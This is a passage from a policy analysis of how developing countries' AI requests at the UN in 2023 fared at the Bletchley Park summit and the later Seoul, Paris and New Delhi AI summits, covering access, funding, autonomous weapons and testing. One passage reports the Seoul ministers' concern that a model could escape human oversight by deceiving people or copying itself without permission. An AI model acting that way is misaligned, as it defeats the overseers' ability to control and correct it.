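Mottley still wanted a regulatory framework to make sure that people used generative AI for good. She supported Guterres's efforts and feared that fake news would destroy the shared facts on which democracy depends. Her point was that governments can give only limited attention to any new problem. According to the United Nations summary, she also pointed out in the speech that 735 million people had suffered from chronic hunger in 2022. A government that expects a hurricane every year has good reason to focus on hurricanes, even if AI could eventually do more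 damage.

### The British speech

Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, by contrast, dealt briefly with the war in Ukraine and other crises, then gave most of his speech on 22 September to AI. In the text the UK government submitted, he said the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He said the summit at Bletchley Park would look at the most serious possible risks, including threats to biosecurity, cyber attacks and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves".

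Dowden responded to anyone who found this sensationalist by quoting a statement in which hundreds of AI developers and academics said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told the Assembly that AI companies aimed to build superintelligence and that some of their staff thought it was only a few years away. But he rejected experts' appeals for a pause in development because he did not believe governments could "hold back the tide".

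Dowden also said AI could ease or even solve every challenge leaders had raised that week, and could be "a democratising tool, open to everyone". He offered no money, compute or training to make this happen. He named like-minded allies in the UN, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD as partners for international work. Most developing countries had no seat in the last three.

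Kakubo and Dowden both hoped that AI would help farmers and patients, but they saw different obstacles. Kakubo, speaking for Zambia, was concerned about the price of devices and internet services, while Dowden concentrated on whether people could keep advanced AI safe and under control. A summit that dealt only with safety and control would not address those prices, so a Zambian official could reasonably wonder what the country would gain from attending.

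### Was there strong support for taking AI risk seriously?

One compiler of the speeches concluded that they indicated surprisingly strong support among the world's governments for taking AI risk seriously. There was certainly much more interest than in 2022. At least eight of the 20 developing countries wanted international rules or cooperation on AI, and none of the 20 is on record as saying that governments were exaggerating the danger. The most dismissive speaker was Malta's prime minister, who complained about headlines on machines taking over, but even he wanted global action to make AI benefit everyone.

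The conclusion is much weaker if "AI risk" means catastrophe or loss of control. The clearest such warnings came from Dowden and from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who said that self-taught machines might eventually control humans. Both spoke for rich countries with large technology industries. Among developing countries, the only evidence is Gonsalves's phrase about uncontrollable chariots, the paragraph he left unread, and Somalia's mention of threats that it did not explain.

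The compiler's selection of speeches also makes support look stronger than it was. The collection contains 25 speakers, eight of them representing developing countries, and leaves out the many governments that did not mention AI. The governments that Digital Watch recorded as supporting Guterres's planned advisory body on AI were Singapore, South Korea, Monaco and Slovenia, all high-income. Developing countries may well have supported it too, but they did not say so in their speeches.

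The speeches suggest that many governments were open to international rules on AI, but few developing countries had yet told the Assembly which dangers the rules should prevent. This openness could have helped the British organisers, because governments without a fixed position are easier to persuade, but it was weak evidence that developing countries shared the organisers' priorities.

### At the side events

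People from developing countries were more specific at the panels and receptions around the Assembly that week. Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, told an audience at the New York Public Library that the biggest issue for countries like his was whether they would get to use AI to improve lives and economies "on the same pace as the West". He added that the West had led even the conversation on governance, Peltz reported. Tijani was asking for access and a share in making the rules. Neither compilation lists Nigeria as having mentioned AI in the General Debate.

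Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, thought AI could narrow gaps in access and wealth that earlier technology had opened. She said better telecommunications would not be enough, because the countries left behind also needed their languages, cultures and histories represented in the development of AI. Companies train language models mostly on text from the internet, much of it in English, so the models tend to work less well in languages with little text online.

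Rose Nakasi, a computer scientist at Makerere University in Uganda, described an example of useful access to AI. Her team had made a 3D-printed adapter that fits a mobile phone to a microscope. The phone photographs a blood sample, and AI software identifies malaria parasites in the image. The system is meant for places with too few pathologists, especially in rural areas. Google's charitable arm had given the laboratory $1.5 million, so even this local project depended partly on foreign money. Nakasi wanted good regulation and thought AI should support human work rather than do all of it.

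On 20 September the UN held an event on its planned High-level Advisory Body on AI. The draft programme gave Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, one of two opening talks and put Etcheverry on a panel about aligning countries' approaches to governance. Another panel was to discuss shared assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. Its speakers came from Google DeepMind, Nokia's research arm, a Swedish university and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so China was the only developing country represented. If that draft is typical of the week, developing countries may have said almost nothing about frontier risk partly because of whom the organisers invited to discuss it.

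### The resolution on autonomous weapons

Developing countries had a specific demand on autonomous weapons and a plan for pursuing it. Ukraine's president feared that AI would learn to fight before it learned to help people. The Philippines wanted international rules on such weapons. Antigua and Barbuda, a high-income member of the G77, wanted a binding ban by 2026 because its prime minister feared criminal gangs would get hold of the weapons.

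This concern is different from frontier AI risk. A drone that recognises vehicles can run on small, specialised software that has little in common with a frontier model. People lose control of the decision to kill because a commander chooses to hand it to a machine, whereas losing control of a frontier model would be unintended. The remedies also differ, since a treaty could require armed forces to keep a human in charge of each attack without affecting how a company trains or tests its models.

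The two concerns can still overlap. Balakrishnan warned that weapons acting almost instantly would leave leaders little time to think and could start or escalate a war by accident, even a nuclear one. Such a war would be a catastrophe whatever kind of AI caused it. Armed forces can also build frontier models into the systems they use to choose targets.

More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments had called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations in the Belén Communiqué, agreed at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023. In the General Debate, Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, cited the communiqué and announced that his country would present a resolution with Austria and Mexico.

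The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, approved the draft resolution on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The votes against came from Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, all low- or middle-income countries. India argued that the subject belonged in existing talks in Geneva. China abstained, while the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

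The resolution was much weaker than the communiqué. It stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, but it did not start treaty negotiations. The sponsors had probably accepted a weaker text to win more votes. Developing countries' influence is still easier to establish here than for most of their requests on AI, because Costa Rica and Mexico had stated their aim months before the text existed and then helped bring it to a vote. Austria, a rich country that had campaigned on the subject for years, also deserves much of the credit.

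In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025 and were open to all states. The First Committee approved a further resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against this one.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report by 2026. The group works by consensus, so Russia, India or the United States can block a text that most developing countries support. Members were due to consider the group's work at a review conference in November 2026. Guterres's 2026 deadline will pass without a treaty in force, because governments would still have to ratify any text agreed at that conference.

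## What did the November 2023 UK summit take from these concerns?

On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, governments agreed to a declaration that included a sentence about helping developing countries build AI capacity, and Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects, beginning in Africa. The declaration does not mention technology transfer, preferential access or an end to restrictions, all of which the G77 had asked for all year. Developing countries' earlier statements may have contributed to the sentence and the funding, but Britain had its own reasons for both.

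### How development reached the agenda

Britain's first plan for the summit did not cover development. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 7 June, the UK government promised to bring together "key countries", leading technology companies and researchers to agree safety measures. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted "likeminded allies" and companies to develop an international framework, and the summit was to build on talks at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The government praised AI in the announcement for helping paralysed people to walk, but did not say how poorer countries might get such technology.

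The summit's plans first left room for development on 4 September, when the UK government published five objectives. Four were about risk and safety. The fifth was to showcase AI's use for good around the world. The government said it wanted nations and citizens everywhere to realise the benefits, and gave medical technology and safer transport as examples. The objective did not commit anyone to sharing those benefits.

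The G77 had been asking for a fairer share of technology since January, early enough to affect this objective. But British officials only began formal talks with other countries about the summit that week. The government said the objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation", and the only consultation it described was a meeting with civil society groups.

The later public consultations were mostly British too. The UK government said it had worked with bodies such as the Royal Society to hear "the widest range of domestic voices". Its summary of these events includes no view from a developing country. It includes some participants' view that open-source AI could give the UK a competitive advantage, but not the argument that open source could give poorer countries access to AI. The summary doesn't cover the government's diplomatic talks, so developing countries may have made requests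 in those talks.

By November the emphasis had changed, and the Bletchley Declaration used the word "inclusive" six times. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's roundtables, lists three priorities for international work over the next year, including sharing AI's benefits in ways that "narrow global inequalities rather than widen them". Most of this language was therefore added in the two months when Britain was negotiating with the governments it wanted to sign.

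### Who came

The organisers said in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* that they would invite a small number of countries and others "who have already done thinking in this area", and limit the event to around 100 participants, though about 150 came. Choosing guests by their prior thinking favoured governments with AI strategies and specialist staff.

Ten of the countries at the summit were low- or middle-income: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Only Rwanda was in the World Bank's lowest income group. ESG Investor's *Inclusivity key to minimising AI's social harms* called the developing world's presence "noticeably scant" and noted that nobody came from Central America. The three African countries were also unusual for their continent. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley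 Declaration’* reported that all three ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI.

Few of the developing countries that had spoken about AI at the UN that year attended the summit. Of the six that addressed the Security Council in July as elected members, only Brazil attended. Mozambique and Ecuador, the two that had raised loss of control, were absent, as were Bangladesh and Cuba, the chair of the G77. Of the 20 developing countries that mentioned AI in the General Debate, five attended. Still, with China and India present, the governments at the summit represented well over half of the world's people.

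The UK government also listed 46 academic and civil society organisations as guests. Four were from developing countries: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI from Beijing, and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Eight people chaired the first day's roundtables, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the only one from an institution in a middle-income country. British ministers chaired all three of the second day's roundtables.

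### What the delegates asked for

Indonesia's requests were the closest to the G77's. According to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA (2023), Deputy Communications Minister Nezar Patria asked for technology transfer, a narrower digital divide and more cooperation between global and local companies. He also proposed inviting all countries to help write communiqués on AI safety, and thought more would take part if the summit became a global platform like UN or G20 meetings. He named mostly present dangers, including deepfakes, phishing, job losses and threats to privacy, according to VOINews' *Indonesia underlines importance of ethical use of AI* (2023). He also thanked Britain for organising the summit.

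China's state broadcaster CGTN (2023) said the country attended "as a developing country". Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, called for a stronger voice for developing countries and for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms", as ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quoted him. He was largely repeating the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier.

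Yi, a prominent Chinese scientist who had warned the Security Council about human extinction in July, was much more doubtful about open source than the Chinese government, which was offering developing countries open access as a benefit. He told the summit that he had benefited from open-source software as a young computer scientist, but that people now had to consider whether the practice could continue with large AI models, because anyone might misuse them. According to the summary of his roundtable, nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release. Yi also wanted every country to have something like an AI safety institute, and a network connecting them.

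India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, was more concerned with accountability than with access. He said governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on social media, which led to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) reported that he wanted platforms to answer for the harm they cause, and a coalition of nations to shape the future of technology rather than "one country or two countries". IndiaAI (2023), a government site, reported that on the second day he invited all nations to December meetings in India, including one of the Global Partnership on AI, which India chaired.

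Ministers from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda commented in the press release about the new money for Africa, where they had reason to talk about benefits. Kenya's Eliud Owalo said the partnership would stop developing countries from being "left behind in the AI revolution", but he also expected it to prepare them better for risks. Rwanda's Paula Ingabire wanted African countries to become "producers, not just consumers". Nigeria's Olatunbosun Tijani said his country should take part in creating value from AI, much as he had argued in New York in September.

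Ukraine was at war, so its worry was more immediate. Its deputy digital minister, Georgiy Dubynskiy, said AI could strengthen computer security but also make cyberattacks simpler and more successful, according to *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The summit's organisers had this kind of misuse in mind.

### What the Declaration gave developing countries

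The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions developing countries once. In that sentence, the governments noted the importance of "inclusive AI and bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". This wording does not commit any government to adopting such policies, and the sentence gives no funding amount, deadline or responsible body.

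The Declaration is stronger on danger. The governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They named misuse and "unintended issues of control" as risks, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. All ten developing countries endorsed this, including Brazil, which had warned about AI-designed pathogens in July. Their endorsement is good evidence that they could accept the British account of the risk, but weaker evidence that they would have raised it themselves, since only five of the ten had mentioned AI in the General Debate.

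| Request or warning earlier in 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Elsewhere at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Close the digital divide (G77) | Importance noted | First-day roundtable suggested education and skills |
| Build capacity (G77) | Welcomed, without money | £80 million programme, beginning in Africa |
| Technology transfer or shared knowledge (G77, Mozambique) | Absent | Indonesia asked for it |
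| Preferential access, no restrictions (G77) | Absent | Participants discussed access to data and compute |
| A share in writing the rules (G77, Nigeria) | "Inclusive global dialogue"; cooperation with further countries | Places on an advisory panel for a scientific report |
| A treaty or other binding rules (Mozambique, Ecuador) | Absent; common principles and codes "where appropriate" | Several participants wanted to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing |
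| An international agency for AI (Bangladesh) | Absent | Support for the UN's advisory body |
| People may lose control of AI (Mozambique) | Included | A roundtable on the subject |

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives more detail about access. Participants pointed out that developing countries may have limited access to the "technology stack" needed to design AI (everything an AI system depends on, from chips to software), yet will still feel its effects. Some considered access to data and compute among the most important conditions for AI safety. Participants also discussed the danger of monopolies, which the G77 had complained about in March and again in Havana. The summary isn't binding and doesn't identify who made these points. It lists equity last among eight subjects for later summits to take up.

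The ten countries had their clearest role in science. The summit commissioned a report on the state of knowledge about frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries. Panel members could comment on the evidence about risk, which gave countries such as Kenya and the Philippines a modest say in how other governments understood the problem. The many countries that had not attended the summit did not get this role.

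Britain did little to publicise the Declaration's passage on development. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), describes an agreement among "leading AI nations". It quotes the warning about catastrophic harm and mentions bias and privacy, but not the digital divide or capacity-building.

### Testing models before release

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan to test new frontier models before and after release for dangers to national security, safety and society. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participating governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

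None of them was a low- or middle-income country, and the only G77 member was Singapore, which is high-income. One analysis of the summit counts Brazil, India and Indonesia as participants, but the British document names none of the three.

The group behind the statement looks a lot like the "likeminded allies" of the June announcement, since it consisted of the G7, the European Union and three countries close to them. The statement was about cooperation between governments and the companies "developing AI within their countries", but whether a country had frontier companies doesn't explain the list very well. Australia took part without a leading frontier developer, and China was left out despite its AI industry.

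Countries that import their AI have a strong interest in such tests, because a dangerous fault in an American model is also present in the version that Kenyans or Indonesians use. The participating governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they judged that they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". In the last line of the statement, they said they would, "as appropriate", look to support testing capabilities in developing countries. This offer was more precise than anything in the Declaration, because it specified a skill that a country could use to protect itself, but it included no funding.

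### The AI for Development programme

The money was in a separate announcement. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) described an £80 million collaboration over five years with Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and partners in Africa. Britain's share was £38 million. The work was to begin in sub-Saharan Africa, with these goals:

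- at least eight responsible-AI laboratories at African universities, new or expanded;
- sound regulation of AI in at least ten countries;
- AI that works in 46 African languages, which 700 million people speak;
- at least five African countries with influence in the worldwide discussion of AI.

The partners also planned to pay for postgraduate training, and for models built on African data with "home-grown skills and computing power".

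This programme came closest of anything at Bletchley to what developing countries had requested. The G77 had asked for training and finance, African specialists in Cape Town had worried about infrastructure, and Chile's science minister had wanted more languages represented. But the sum was small: £80 million over five years, roughly what a company might spend on training one frontier model in 2023. In its June announcement, the British government mentioned a plan to spend £900 million on compute at home, more than twenty times its contribution to the programme.

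The programme started in April 2024 and will run until March 2029, according to *AI for Development* (2025), an official review by the FCDO, Britain's foreign and development ministry. The review put the programme's value at £53 million, or £63.6 million with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The ministry, which scores its own programmes, gave the first year an A+, meaning that results moderately exceeded expectations.

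Later figures for the budget differ. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) gives £58 million for the British and Canadian partnership, while ThePrint reported more than £100 million. The sources may be counting different partners, and neither figure necessarily covers the same things as the original £80 million, so it is unclear from them whether the funders kept their promise in full. Digital Watch's session summary, *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*, lists Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Gates Foundation among the partners in 2026, but not the United States, one of the original funders.

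Support for compute took longer. In February 2026 the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) announced a compute hub at the University of Cape Town and a hub for 40 African languages, six fewer than the 2023 target. The university says the compute hub will have the largest cluster of AI chips for research at any African higher education institution and will let researchers train and test their own systems. One cluster will not meet the continent's needs, but it may help researchers who could not otherwise rent the chips.

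The programme has also started supporting safety work through the African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, again in Cape Town. The UK government called the hub the programme's twelfth laboratory. The original target was eight laboratories at African universities, but the government describes the twelve as "global", so some may be outside Africa. The hub could eventually do some of the testing that the governments at Bletchley had offered to support.

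### Small forums and wide ones

The summit's critics wanted more countries to take part, but a larger meeting has drawbacks. Before the summit, Adan set out both sides in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. ("Global South" is a looser name for developing countries.) She thought governments in rich countries underestimated the case for inclusion.

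Small groups of countries can agree more quickly, especially if their members already think alike. They may also be enough for the most urgent work, since only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, and most of the risk comes from those companies. If these countries adopt good rules, others can follow later. Adan gave the example of the OECD's minimum tax on companies, which began among rich and large economies and spread to more than 130 countries.

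The tax deal also shows what can go wrong. Kenya and Nigeria, two of the three African guests at Bletchley, refused to join it in 2021. In the same month as the summit, African governments won a vote in a General Assembly committee to begin work on a UN tax convention, in which every state would have a say from the start.

Adan's strongest reason for forums that include many countries was that AI capabilities spread as development becomes cheaper, knowledge circulates, and people publish tools that anyone can download. A single country that fails to stop the publication of software for designing biological weapons could endanger all the others, so an agreement among the leading developers would probably fail unless others joined. This safety argument should persuade even someone who doesn't care about fairness.

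Adan also expected governments to be more committed to rules they had helped to write. Two earlier agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeiting, had faltered after rich countries negotiated them without most other countries. She thought AI rules could meet the same mistrust, because poorer countries may see limits on the spread of technology as limits on their own development. Her other reasons were that these countries have useful expertise, such as in labelling data for AI companies, and that people affected by the rules deserve a say in them.

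Finally, she warned that China might organise developing countries if Western governments left them out, and pointed to its BRICS study group. In July 2026 China held a signing ceremony in Shanghai for a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke at it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. None of those three countries had been at Bletchley. This fits her warning, but China had its own reasons to build such a body and might have done so even if Britain had invited more countries.

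Britain in effect used both kinds of forum. It got 28 countries and the European Union to endorse a broad text on the first day, then agreed on testing with a smaller group of allies on the second. That was a reasonable way to get quick agreement on testing from the countries with most of the leading companies, but it lacked a way for other countries to join the smaller group. The testing statement mentions expanding cooperation, but not what a country would have to do to take part.

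### Present harms and future ones

Several participants thought the summit risked neglecting harms that AI was already causing. The chair's summary records disagreement over which risks should come first, and says many participants wanted governments to tackle present and future risks together. Indonesia's list of dangers and India's complaint about social media were mainly about present harms. The roundtable on AI in society went further and said that AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Its members used the organisers' language to argue that bias and inequality were just as serious.

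The programme supports part of the complaint. Three of the first day's eight roundtables dealt with misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and one covered subjects ranging from crime and elections to global inequality. The other four were about what companies, governments and scientists should do. The results for frontier risk included a plan for testing and a new British institute, though the institute was also to study bias and misinformation. But for most present harms, governments only affirmed that action was urgent and pointed to work in other forums, many of which had few developing countries as members.

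Poor countries have a large stake in whether someone tests frontier models properly, even if they would not put the subject first on their own agenda, so they would not necessarily have been better off if the summit had ignored frontier risk. Adan noted that the misuse and safety failures of AI systems can affect all countries, wherever the developers are. A hospital in Kigali that relies on a foreign model is exposed to its faults, and criminals can use the same model against a Kenyan bank as against a British one. Poorer states often have fewer specialists to repair the damage.

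Present and frontier harms are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. If a new frontier model gave sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Kinyarwanda, that would be both a frontier AI accident and the kind of unequal performance that worried the summit's critics. Participants at Bletchley recognised that some risks depend on where and how people use a model, and discussed testing during deployment as well as development. Such tests would need people who know the local language and health system, which is a practical reason to include developing countries in the work.

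The objection is stronger when it is about attention. If a government has three AI specialists and they spend the year on loss of control, they may have no time left for a faulty system that decides who receives welfare payments. It is hard to know whether Bletchley had this effect, because without it rich countries might have held a summit on bias or access, or no summit at all.

### Did developing countries change the result?

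The June announcement cited experts who had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, six weeks before Mozambique and Ecuador raised loss of control in the Security Council. The two countries' speeches therefore cannot be the reason the subject was on the summit's agenda, though they may have reassured British officials that it would interest governments outside the G7.

The timing is consistent with developing countries having influenced the sentence on capacity-building. It was missing from the plans in June and September but present in November, after Britain had talked to the guests. It can't have been a response to speeches at the summit, because the governments released the Declaration on the first day. The wording is little help in tracing the sentence's origin, since "digital divide" and "capacity building" were stock UN phrases. Britain also wanted China, India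 and Brazil to sign, and a friendly sentence about development was a small concession that would make that easier. That would also be a kind of influence, although it would come from the value of their signatures rather than the force of their arguments.

The Bletchley Declaration's list of ethical concerns, which runs from human rights and transparency to privacy and data protection, follows the G20 leaders' New Delhi declaration of September almost word for word. So does its call for a "pro-innovation" approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Türkiye had agreed to that language as G20 members, with India as chair, but so had Britain and the United States. The borrowed passages are about ethics and regulation, not access to technology. The G20 leaders had also promised to share AI's benefits equitably, but the drafters at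 Bletchley did not copy that phrase.

Participants' own accounts suggest that they had limited influence over the drafting. Indonesia's delegate praised the summit but asked for a more open way of writing communiqués, which suggests he was not content with this one. The chair wrote in the summary that people raised compute, monopolies and present harms. This is fairly believable, because Britain had tried to keep the summit focused on other things, but some of those people may have been academics or campaigners from rich countries.

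African requests are one of several possible explanations for the £80 million. African governments and specialists had asked for this kind of help months before, and three African ministers publicly welcomed it. However, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Sweden's aid agency had been running an African research programme called AI4D since 2020. Britain also gained from announcing the money at the summit. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart of* (2024) later credited Britain with combining a focus on safety with concern for poorer countries. African requests may have affected the amount or the choice of projects, but the funders could have arrived at much the same programme by expanding AI4D.

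## Did later AI summits move towards the developing countries' agenda?

Later summits moved a long way towards developing countries in membership and subject, but much less in what governments promised. Ten developing countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and 41 signed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. Governments also met in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and over the four summits the main subject changed from the dangers of frontier AI to the spread of its benefits. But the New Delhi declaration does not commit any state to share technology, compute or money. It also leaves out catastrophic risk, which several developing countries had raised at the UN.

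### The four summits compared

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Stated aims | Understand and reduce frontier risks | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public interest, sustainability, access to infrastructure | "People, planet and progress" |
| Low- and middle-income signatories | 10 of 28 countries | Leaders: 0 of 10; ministers: 9 of 27 | About 18 of 58 | 41 of 90 |
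| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", with examples | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Access | Capacity-building welcomed | Help with designing and developing AI | Digital divides, open models | Affordable AI resources for all countries |
| Money or compute | £80 million programme, beginning in Africa | None in the statements | $400 million for a new foundation | None in the declaration; over $200 billion in investment announcements |
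| References to "AI safety" | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The last row comes from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India. For Seoul, they counted the phrase in the leaders' declaration. Counting a phrase is a crude measure, because a text can discuss a danger under another name, but here the wording of the declarations supports the same conclusion.

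Attendance was wider than the signatures suggest. Singh and colleagues put the number of countries with delegations in New Delhi at more than 100.

### Two sets of signatures in Seoul

Leaders and ministers signed separate texts in Seoul, and developing countries signed only the ministers' text. The leaders' declaration, published by the UK government (2024), came from the European Union and the same ten high-income countries that had agreed on testing models at Bletchley. A day later, ministers from 27 countries signed a longer statement. Nine of these were developing countries, made up of Mexico and all those that had been at Bletchley except Brazil and China.

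The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described the dangers of AI more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping terrorists and other non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, or by escaping human oversight, for example if it deceived people or copied itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda thus endorsed a fuller account of loss of control than any developing country had given at the UN in 2023.

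The passages on access were also better than Bletchley's. Ministers said that countries should share AI's benefits equitably, and saw a need for joint research and training with developing countries to improve those countries' abilities in "AI design, development and utilization". Abilities in design and development would make them producers of AI, as Rwanda's minister had asked at Bletchley. The ministers also promised small companies and universities easier access to AI resources, but only "while respecting and safeguarding intellectual property rights", which leaves the owners free to refuse. They did not name a sum of money for any of these measures.

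### Paris without American and British signatures

India chaired the Paris summit with France, the first time a developing country had helped to run one of these meetings. The signatories of the summit's statement, who included South Africa, Senegal, Cambodia and the African Union Commission, announced action to "bridge digital divides" and favoured solutions based on open AI models. Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI, started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies.

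The signatories praised the earlier summits' safety work but added little to it, and their statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security, according to Singh and colleagues. The American vice-president said at the summit that discussion should turn to AI's opportunities, and that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation. Since chip exports depend on American law, a statement on access without an American signature could do little to change access to compute.

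### What India wanted

The think tank CPPR's *India AI Summit* describes India's framing of the summit as an intentional move away from a focus on risk. In an article summarised in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*, two Indian officials wanted developing nations to go from being "AI takers" to "AI makers". They thought this would require wider access to compute, data and ways of putting AI to use.

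India's preparations were fairly open. It chaired seven working groups, each with co-chairs from other countries, and consulted more than 500 organisations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. India also held sessions in several cities abroad, including Cape Town. British officials had consulted mostly domestic groups before the Bletchley summit.

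### What the New Delhi declaration commits states to

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Rwanda had been the only low-income country at Bletchley, but other low-income countries also endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, including Mozambique and the Gambia. Cuba and Bangladesh signed too, as did the United States, Britain, China and Russia. But the list includes only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana are not on it, and neither is Ecuador.

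In the declaration, governments recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible so that all countries could "develop, adopt and deploy AI". This is the broadest wording on access in any of the four summits' main texts, but its effect is small because governments did not undertake to provide that access. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages.

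The governments also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for access to basic AI resources that respects "national laws". American export controls are national laws, so a government can support the charter and still bar its companies from selling chips to another signatory. The charter provides neither the preferential access nor the freedom from restrictions that the G77's leaders had asked for in Havana.

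Although a developing country hosted the summit, the declaration does not mention developing countries by name, the digital divide or technology transfer. The United States may have found the phrase "all countries" easier to accept than wording that gave poorer countries a special claim.

The declaration contains even less about danger, and the word "risk" does not appear in it. Governments said that it remained important to understand AI's "potential security aspects", and supported voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and suitable policy. They did not mention misuse, biological weapons or human oversight. They also did not mention AI that nobody could safely control, although Mozambique was a signatory and its minister had warned the Security Council about it.

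### What India's summit has delivered

Most of the results so far are documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the Indian government's own list, has 12 entries, including the charter, a guidance note on governance and principles for retraining workers. Singh and colleagues found that only 25 countries and organisations had endorsed the charter by the end of April, compared with 92 for the declaration.

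A platform for sharing tests and tools could be of more direct use to a small government. One working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of ways to test AI systems in developing countries. The declaration includes what appears to be the same project, under the name Trusted AI Commons. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group, found that the platform was the summit's only concrete progress on standards and testing but had yet to launch publicly. The report came out in the month of the summit, so the platform may have advanced since.

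Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, voluntarily agreed to publish anonymous figures on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves badly. The first figures are due by the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. These commitments could help a ministry in Nepal find out whether a model works in Nepali, but they would not give the ministry any control over the model.

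The Indian government's compute pledge was for India itself, with a target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips most used for AI, by the end of 2026. India also attracted most of the attention for the $200 billion of announced investment, which businesses will spend where they expect a return. Other developing countries received no comparable offer of compute at the summit. Britain announced a compute hub in Cape Town that month, but as part of the aid programme it had begun at Bletchley.

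### Kenya in the network of safety institutes

The first summit also led governments to set up national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models and study their dangers. In Seoul, leaders agreed to connect these institutes in a network. The same ten high-income countries backed both the leaders' declaration and the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). By the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined as the only developing country.

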